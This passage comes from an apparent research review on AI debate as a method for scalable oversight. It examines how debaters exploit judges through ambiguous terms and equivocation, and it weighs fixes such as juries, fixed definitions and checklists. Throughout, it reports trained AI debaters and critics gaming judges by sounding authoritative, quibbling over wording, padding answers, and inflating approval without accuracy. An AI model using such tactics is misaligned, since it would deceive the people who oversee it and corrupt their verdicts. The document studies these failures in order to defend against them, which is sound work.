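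Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, especially since both conditions held or failed together. The size of the gain also depends on the setup. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With a stronger judge as well, it fell to 1.9, which was not statistically significant. The gain shrank mainly because the judges became better at evaluating an answer without a critic's help, while accuracy with debate hardly fell.

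*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update from June 2026, complicates the distinction between checking and deferring. The update added mathematics and found that debate helped in five of eight pairings. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.88 when the critic was correct to 0.47 when the critic was mistaken. Some of that drop is natural, because critics make more mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal still concluded that the judges were probably often accepting the critic's view without scrutiny. The judge in that pairing had done its own check in 98% of the correct verdicts they reviewed on code, so a judge can apparently work through a problem itself and still adopt the critic's answer.

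*Debate with self play best of n optimization* gives a small example of this. The experiment imitates training by generating 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each, then selecting the ones that do best with the judge. One solution used a formula for the average length of a random walk. A weak critique gave no case where the formula failed, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique tried a walker who starts in the middle of three points in a row and stops after visiting both ends. According to this critique, the answer was 4 steps, but the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

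The formula is wrong, but so is the critique. The first step reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes 4 more steps on average, so the correct answer is 5. The judge, which had to reply with a single word and no reasoning, reached the right verdict because of a specific counterexample whose arithmetic was wrong.

In the same experiment, adding a critic reduced judge exploitation on programming problems and on formal proofs in the language Lean, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no significant further gain. A rebuttal helped on code and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about critics, that training them alongside the solver is essential, because an untrained critic did no better than none in preliminary runs.

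The difference may come from the methods. Selection works on one question at a time and is limited to arguments the model already makes occasionally, whereas a model in training can discover a tactic that works across many questions. Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of their problems and found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. Complaining that the wording is ambiguous takes little mathematics and fits almost any problem, so a model could learn this tactic in training even if selection missed it.

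The solver can still improve when the critic exploits the judge. In another team's experiment with easier mathematics problems, published in July 2026, the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones, but the solver's accuracy still rose. This can happen because the solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. In an invented example, the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. If a harsh critic cuts those rates to 40% and 10%, the gap is still 30 points. A quibble that works equally well against every answer therefore does limited damage, but one that worked mainly against correct answers would do much more.

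### Questions whose terms are contested

Most terms in a competition problem have one accepted meaning, and the answer key settles any doubt about the intended reading. Kenton and colleagues' judge could also solve two thirds of the problems alone, so it could find that a quibble made no difference. These conditions probably explain why quibbles rarely won a majority. On a question such as whether a policy is fair, the judge can't check the debaters' claims by calculating the answer. It first has to decide what "fair" means, which may be what the debaters are arguing about.

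An earlier experiment by Elasky and colleagues gives some evidence of what happens when the question is less clear. They ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, each with a written specification and automatic tests. In these debates, the judge approved 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. The researchers then reviewed the tasks, mostly using AI models, and found that 552 of the specifications had more than one reasonable reading.

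In one task, a program had to produce a series of dates, with the start and end dates both "inclusive". From January 1 to January 10, that suggests ten dates, and both debaters wrote programs that produced ten. The judge approved them, but the test required nine. Some of the judge's apparent errors were therefore sensible readings of a badly written task, so the 90% figure overstates how badly debate misled the judge.

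Elasky and colleagues argue that ambiguity hurts debate more than consultancy because only debate rewards a critic for exploiting it. They changed the specification or tests of 768 tasks and dropped four in which the two readings led to opposite verdicts. They describe these repairs as removing critics' "free wins". The repairs are sensible for a benchmark, but the cleaned tasks can't be used to test how debate copes with ambiguity. Their main experiments use other benchmarks, chosen partly because the scoring matched the intent of each task.

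A critic that is free to agree may have the reverse problem and accept a bad reading too easily. In one of the trial debates in mathematics, the answer to a puzzle about giving candy to 25 students depended on how one read the phrase "regardless of how many questions". The solver chose a reading that gave 300, which was wrong. The critic checked the arithmetic and endorsed the answer without examining the reading. Someone needed to argue about the wording, and a protocol that discouraged all such arguments would have made this mistake more likely.

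For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful AI judge that isn't used in training. Such a judge could catch many factual mistakes and crude attempts at persuasion. The method is less convincing for contested terms, because if both judges had learned the same habits of interpretation, they might accept the same slanted definition, and their agreement would look like accuracy.

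The repaired BigCodeBench would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one critic on the original tasks and another on the rewritten versions, then count how often each critic objected to the wording and how often it won the verdict with those objections. Since the rewriting aimed to keep the tasks equally difficult, most of any difference between the critics should come from the ambiguity. Researchers could also check whether solvers trained on the original, ambiguous tasks learned to say which reading they had chosen.

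## Proposed reforms to judging, and how far they have been tested

Researchers have suggested making judges harder to exploit by designing the debate to account for the judge's mistakes, replacing the single judge with a jury, fixing the meanings of words in advance, or having judges work through a checklist. Juries have the most supporting evidence. But no published experiment seems to have tested any of these reforms against a definitional maneuver, so the case for each rests on theory or on results with other kinds of error.

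### Designing around the judge's mistakes

In 2025, two researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute proposed a rule for debates whose judge makes systematic mistakes. They model the human judge as an oracle, H: X → ΔY, which answers questions without revealing how it reached its answers. X is the set of questions and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers, so the judge may answer the same question differently on different occasions.

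Asking the judge the same question many times can correct random mistakes, but systematic mistakes recur each time, so the protocol has to reach its conclusion through other questions. The proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

Suppose Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob picks a set of at most a fraction ε of all questions, on which he doesn't trust the judge. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any set of at most a fraction ε of the questions.

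This could help against equivocation. In OpenAI's iceberg debate, the false conclusion depended on the claim that the iceberg's displacement increases. Under the new rule, Bob could put questions about "the iceberg's displacement" in his set and answer them himself. Alice would have to argue without that phrase, perhaps by discussing the ice and the trapped air separately, and the false conclusion would no longer follow. An honest debater could also argue without the phrase and still reach their conclusion.

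A dishonest Alice could adapt by using many vague phrases instead of one, until the doubtful questions no longer fit in Bob's set. The rule also gives a dishonest Bob a lot of power. One reader of the proposal described a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. Questions about that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob could rewrite every answer that matters. Alice would then lose even if she was right, unless she could prove her claim without the judge.

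The rule's effect also depends on which questions count toward ε, which the proposal leaves open. Suppose an ambiguity confuses judges in one everyday question in 1,000. Debaters trained to win will look for it, so it might appear in 300 of every 1,000 questions that judges answer in their debates. An ε of 1% would be high enough for everyday questions but far too low for debates. If researchers count the questions trained debaters ask, they can observe those questions but can't assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. If they count everyday questions instead, Bob's set could cover most of an unusual debate.

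It is also hard to choose ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in the discussion that followed the proposal was to have teams of experts spend longer on some questions, which should give more accurate answers to compare with. Another was to raise ε until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it a little.

A deeper difficulty is that people can disagree about an ambiguous question without any of them being wrong. Suppose a hotel is 25 minutes' walk from the station, and 60 of 100 people say it is "near". A protocol that treats their disagreement as noise would assign more and more confidence to "yes" as more people were polled.

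Li and colleagues also treat human judgment as a black box, and note that in classical complexity theory, opening the box makes much stronger protocols possible. With a human judge, that could mean asking how they interpreted "near". Nobody seems to have tested the 2025 proposal with people or language models, and anyone doing so would first have to decide which questions count.

### Why a jury can make things worse

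A jury might catch mistakes that a single judge would miss. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested parts of the idea in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Several of them had also run the 2025 debates about moral dilemmas.

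The hope that a panel will judge more accurately than a single judge rests on a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces to Condorcet in 1785. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges and 92% with eleven.

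By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when most judges are wrong. In the following table, a maneuver fools a given share of judges, and the jury decides by majority.

| Single judges fooled | Juries of 3 fooled | Juries of 11 fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% |

Voting therefore protects against maneuvers that fool a minority of judges but makes those that fool a majority more effective. You can't tell from a judge's average accuracy which kind is present. Suppose half of all debates contain a maneuver that fools 60% of judges, and the other half are so easy that every judge gets them right. A single judge is right 70% of the time, just as before. But a jury of eleven is right 62% of the time, and a very large jury about 50%, because it gets almost every debate with the maneuver wrong.

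Training would make this worse. With a jury of eleven, a trick that fools one person in five wins almost no verdicts, while one that fools three in five wins 75% of them. Debaters would therefore drop eccentric arguments and look for mistakes that most people make. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata stress that a jury must be reliable in the worst case, on whatever claims a debater can steer the debate toward. Claims that equivocate on common words may be such a case, because people who speak the same language will tend to miss the same shift in meaning.

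Standard theory also treats each extra vote for conviction as further evidence of guilt. *When Consensus Acquits* challenges this for cases where someone could capture the whole panel. It cites the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Most unanimous verdicts in AI debates would probably occur because the answer was obvious. But when a claim is ambiguous, unanimity may only show that the ambiguity misled every judge.

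### An experiment with human juries

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of rival statements, one true in each pair, about ten scientific and technical topics, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that scientists can't photograph a black hole.

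The study included 507 human judgments. In some conditions, participants also discussed the debate, either with other people or with two AI models that each defended one of the statements.

| Who decided | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, with a single adviser (consultancy) | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| One person, with a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
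| One person, with a debate, then asked a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| People who then talked to each other | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who then talked to two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three people | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The gains were statistically significant only for the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, and for the two kinds of voting (p = 0.028 for each). The gain on related questions could easily be chance. Of those 92, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. This is good evidence that the debates corrected false beliefs, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and had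 more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people.

The researchers formed the voting groups afterwards by combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate but never met as a group. The table compares each group's vote before the debate with its vote after it, so most of the 19-point rise comes from the debate itself. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Majority voting therefore added about four points, as Condorcet's formula predicts for three independent judges. Before the debate, slightly fewer than half of individuals were right, and the groups did worse than the individuals, which the formula also predicts.

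Weighting votes by confidence added about three more points. People who rated their confidence at 75 or higher after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis. But debaters could learn to raise judges' confidence without making them more accurate. In the consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. A crisp definition that seems to settle the question could have a similar effect, and the weighting would then make the misled judges' votes count for more.

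Discussion changed little, with six people moving to the right answer afterward and seven moving away from it. This result is mildly discouraging for World Schools panels, which confer in the hope that one judge noticed something the others missed. However, the participants had all read the same short debate, so they may have had little to tell each other. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists confidence-weighted voting and discussion among judges as open questions, and one experiment with 72 voting groups hardly settles them.

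### Juries of AI models

AI juries would be much cheaper than human ones, but the evidence for them is weaker. Carro and colleagues gave each AI judge a general belief, either true or false, in its instructions and formed panels in which one side outnumbered the other by one judge. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority voting was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. The accuracy of weighted voting rose from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither gain was statistically significant, and panels of seven did no better.

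These results are weak evidence of how AI juries perform in ordinary use, because the researchers assigned the false beliefs and designed the test so that accuracy started near 50%. They do show that when two of three judges held the same false belief, the vote usually preserved it, and that adding more judges with that belief didn't help.

Discussion among identical models could reduce accuracy. When Carro and colleagues required consensus, the accuracy of three-judge panels fell from 49.0% before discussion to 44.0% after it. More than half of the judges in the minority switched sides, compared with 5% of those in the majority. When consensus wasn't required, minority judges who started with the right answer abandoned it more often (26%) than those who started with the wrong answer corrected it (18%). The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models from different companies and gave them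 different personas, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This was the study's best result for AI juries, but it is unclear whether the mix of models or the personas made the difference, and the study didn't test voting with mixed panels.

Other work suggests that AI judges make very similar mistakes even when nobody plants them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly errors correlate within a jury, on a scale where 0 means the jurors err independently and 1 means they always err together. Juries of Qwen3 models scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and juries of MiniMax models between 0.66 and 0.71. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent when all the jurors had the same instructions.

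*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no jury significantly better than its best single member on tasks with written scoring criteria. On 83 items where a specialized model called Jev was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three large language models was the same wrong answer 82 times. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that three-model juries added only 0.06 points to accuracy of about 89%, and that discussion lowered accuracy in every setup tested. Its judges could see the correct answer, which makes the task easier than judging a debate. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI judges became more biased after debating each other.

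When a model learns to get wrong answers past one judge, those answers can also get past others. In an experiment with grade-school mathematics, a model trained on its own judgments raised its approval rate from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of three judges still accepted 55% of the resulting wrong answers. A stronger judge would probably accept fewer of them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, adding meaningless padding to an answer misled the weakest judge 55% of the time and the strongest about 13%. But even a 13% success rate is enough for a debater to discover the tactic during training.

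None of these experiments included a debater who shifted the meaning of a word. Mixed juries seem worth testing against this tactic, ideally with jurors who speak different languages or work in different fields, because they may not all find the same reading of a word natural.

### Agreeing on meanings before the debate

People can also try to remove the ambiguity before the debate starts. Carro and colleagues gave each debater a general stance as well as a specific statement, and required every argument to fit both. For instance, one specific statement is that the United States supported research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s but concluded that it wasn't viable. A debater could defend this statement while admitting that Concorde flew, and the two sides might end up saying much the same thing in different words. Under the rule, this debater also had to maintain that nobody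 had developed an aircraft capable of reliable supersonic flight.

The rule was meant to stop debaters from exploiting linguistic ambiguity. The immediate worry was that models trained to be truthful would avoid defending a falsehood, not that they would trick the judge. But the rule should also make a motte-and-bailey harder, since debaters can't retreat to an easier claim that contradicts their general stance.

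One of the published debates shows how a debater can get around this rule. The debater was assigned the stance that no aircraft could reach supersonic speeds "reliably". When the honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The rule held the debater to the wording of the assigned stance, but the vague word "reliably" left room to treat Concorde as not really counting.

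The researchers also wrote definitions into some of the statements. Both stances on nuclear fusion specify reactions that people start and control in a laboratory, not those in nuclear weapons, so a debater can't win by insisting that fusion only counts if it powers a city. The stances on exascale computing specify a billion billion calculations per second. The statements about 3D-printed human organs have no definition, so a debater could still argue whether a patch of printed tissue is an organ.

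Comparing the topics with and without definitions might show whether definitions help, but the topics also differ in other ways. The rule about general stances applied to every debate and consultancy, so nobody can tell what it contributed to the 16-point gain in accuracy.

A definition works best when it comes from the person who asked the question. If the two debaters must agree on one, the debater who would lose under the ordinary meaning has no reason to accept that meaning. Two copies of the same model might also settle on a meaning that suits them both but isn't what the person wanted. Information slides in parliamentary debate and the question-definer in OpenAI's experiments avoid these problems by leaving the choice to someone who isn't competing.

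Setting default definitions takes less work. Kenton and colleagues told their judge that debaters could use standard definitions from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. A solver then doesn't need to define "prime", but the default doesn't settle whether x is real or complex when both are standard, which is the kind of gap the critic learned to complain about.

For some questions, no definition chosen in advance will be neutral. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list "plural and contested values" as an obstacle to human supervision, separately from biased judgment. People may disagree about whether a tax is fair because they care about different things. Choosing one definition of "fair" then decides the question before the debate starts. It would be more honest to debate the tax's effects and let readers apply their own standard.

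Screening out ill-posed questions, as the experiments with science fiction stories did, avoids such trouble entirely, but it leaves out many of the questions people ask. If debaters can influence the screening, a debater who expects to lose would also have a reason to try to get the question rejected.

### Finding that a dispute is only verbal

A judge could be allowed to find that the debaters disagree only about a word, instead of ambiguity being removed beforehand. In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for such disputes, which is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything relevant. If one debater says that the hotel is near the station and the other says that it isn't, the judge can forbid "near" and ask how far apart they are. If both answer 25 minutes on foot, the dispute was verbal, and the useful verdict is "25 minutes on foot".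 If one answers 10 minutes and the other 25, they disagree about a fact, and the debate should continue on that.

This test could also defeat an equivocation. A debater who has used "displacement" in two senses would have to describe each without the word, making it obvious that they are different quantities. The test would be less useful for words such as "ought" or "conscious", which are hard to replace with anything simpler. A debater could also claim that any convenient word is equally hard to replace.

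Rewarding a verdict of "verbal" is harder, because no single reward gives debaters the right incentive in both verbal and substantive disputes. Suppose the verdict gives each debater half a point, while a normal win gives one. A dishonest debater with a 30% chance of winning would prefer the half point, so they would argue that every dispute is verbal. Lowering the reward to 0.1 points would remove that incentive. But in a dispute that really is verbal, each debater may have about a 50% chance of winning, so neither would ask for a verdict that gives them only 0.1.

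Judges would therefore have to apply the test without waiting for a debater to request it. They could also require anyone who calls a dispute verbal to give the answer under each reading, and ignore the complaint if the answers are the same. This would rule out the dog owner's objection to the word "bit" but still let an honest debater correct a misunderstanding. Kenton and colleagues' failed attempts to allow draws suggest that an extra verdict can spoil training, but those draws didn't require the judge to decide anything about meaning. Nobody seems to have tested a judge who could rule that a dispute was verbal.

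### Checklists and rubrics

A checklist would make judges look for definitional maneuvers before choosing a winner. They might check whether each side used its main term in the same sense throughout, and whether the answer would change under the other side's definition. A rubric also assigns points to each item.

*Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) documented trial judges' tendency to rely on fast, intuitive thinking and proposed similar tools to slow them down, including checklists and a structured review of several factors. According to Liu and colleagues, such measures have reduced the differences between judges' decisions. Debate also needs those decisions to be correct, and judges can agree more closely and still be wrong. For example, a checklist that gave credit for defining one's terms might lead every judge to favor whoever offered a slanted definition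 first.

Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges of AI debates to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding, but they haven't tested this. Their detective-story experiment gives a small reason for caution. An AI judge scored every debate with a rubric adapted from Public Forum debate, and the researchers rewrote any debate in which either side fell short. The manipulated debates all passed, yet the four kinds of manipulation, taken together, still swayed human readers. This suggests that general standards of good debating aren't enough. It doesn't show that a rubric aimed at manipulation would fail, because this one was meant to ensure decent debates.

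Written criteria have a mixed record with AI judges. Kenton and colleagues told the judge that worked without a critic to ignore persuasive language and to reject solutions that relied on advanced results without proving them. The solver learned to exploit this judge anyway, largely by sounding authoritative. The instructions may still have slowed the exploitation, but the team didn't test this by training a solver against a judge without them.

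Judges can also apply the same rule very differently. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had three AI models examine 300 solutions to science problems for shortcuts that reached the answer without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Gemini flagged 26.4% of the solutions and Claude 25.8%, and they agreed closely on which ones. GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%, apparently because it responded to stricter rules by flagging more. A rule against shifting definitions could easily be applied just as unevenly, with one judge enforcing it only in clear cases and another seeing a shift whenever a debater rephrased a sentence.

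Debaters would adapt to a checklist once their reward depended on it. A debater could earn points for consistent terms by picking a slanted definition and sticking to it. If judges penalized inconsistency, debaters would constantly accuse each other of it, much as Lincoln-Douglas debaters accuse each other of breaking rules. Checklist questions about the answer are probably safer than questions about conduct. For example, "Would the verdict be different under the other definition?" is harder to exploit than "Did either side change its definition?", because a debater gains nothing by complaining about a change that doesn't affect the verdict.

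In one untested proposal, a third AI model flags claims that seem likely to exploit a known human bias, and the judge either sees a warning or doesn't see the claim at all. A model could flag changes of meaning in the same way, and would probably notice more of them than a tired reader. But withholding claims is risky because honest debaters also need to redefine terms, and a debater could learn during training to avoid the flags without becoming more honest.

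Checklists would be the easiest of these reforms to test. Researchers could use the detective-story design, replace the jargon and fallacies with an equivocation by one side, and give half of the judges a checklist. If the equivocating side won 60% of the verdicts without the checklist and 50% with it, they would need about 385 judges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also include debates in which an honest debater corrects a misleading use of a word, because a checklist that made judges penalize the correction would do more harm than good.
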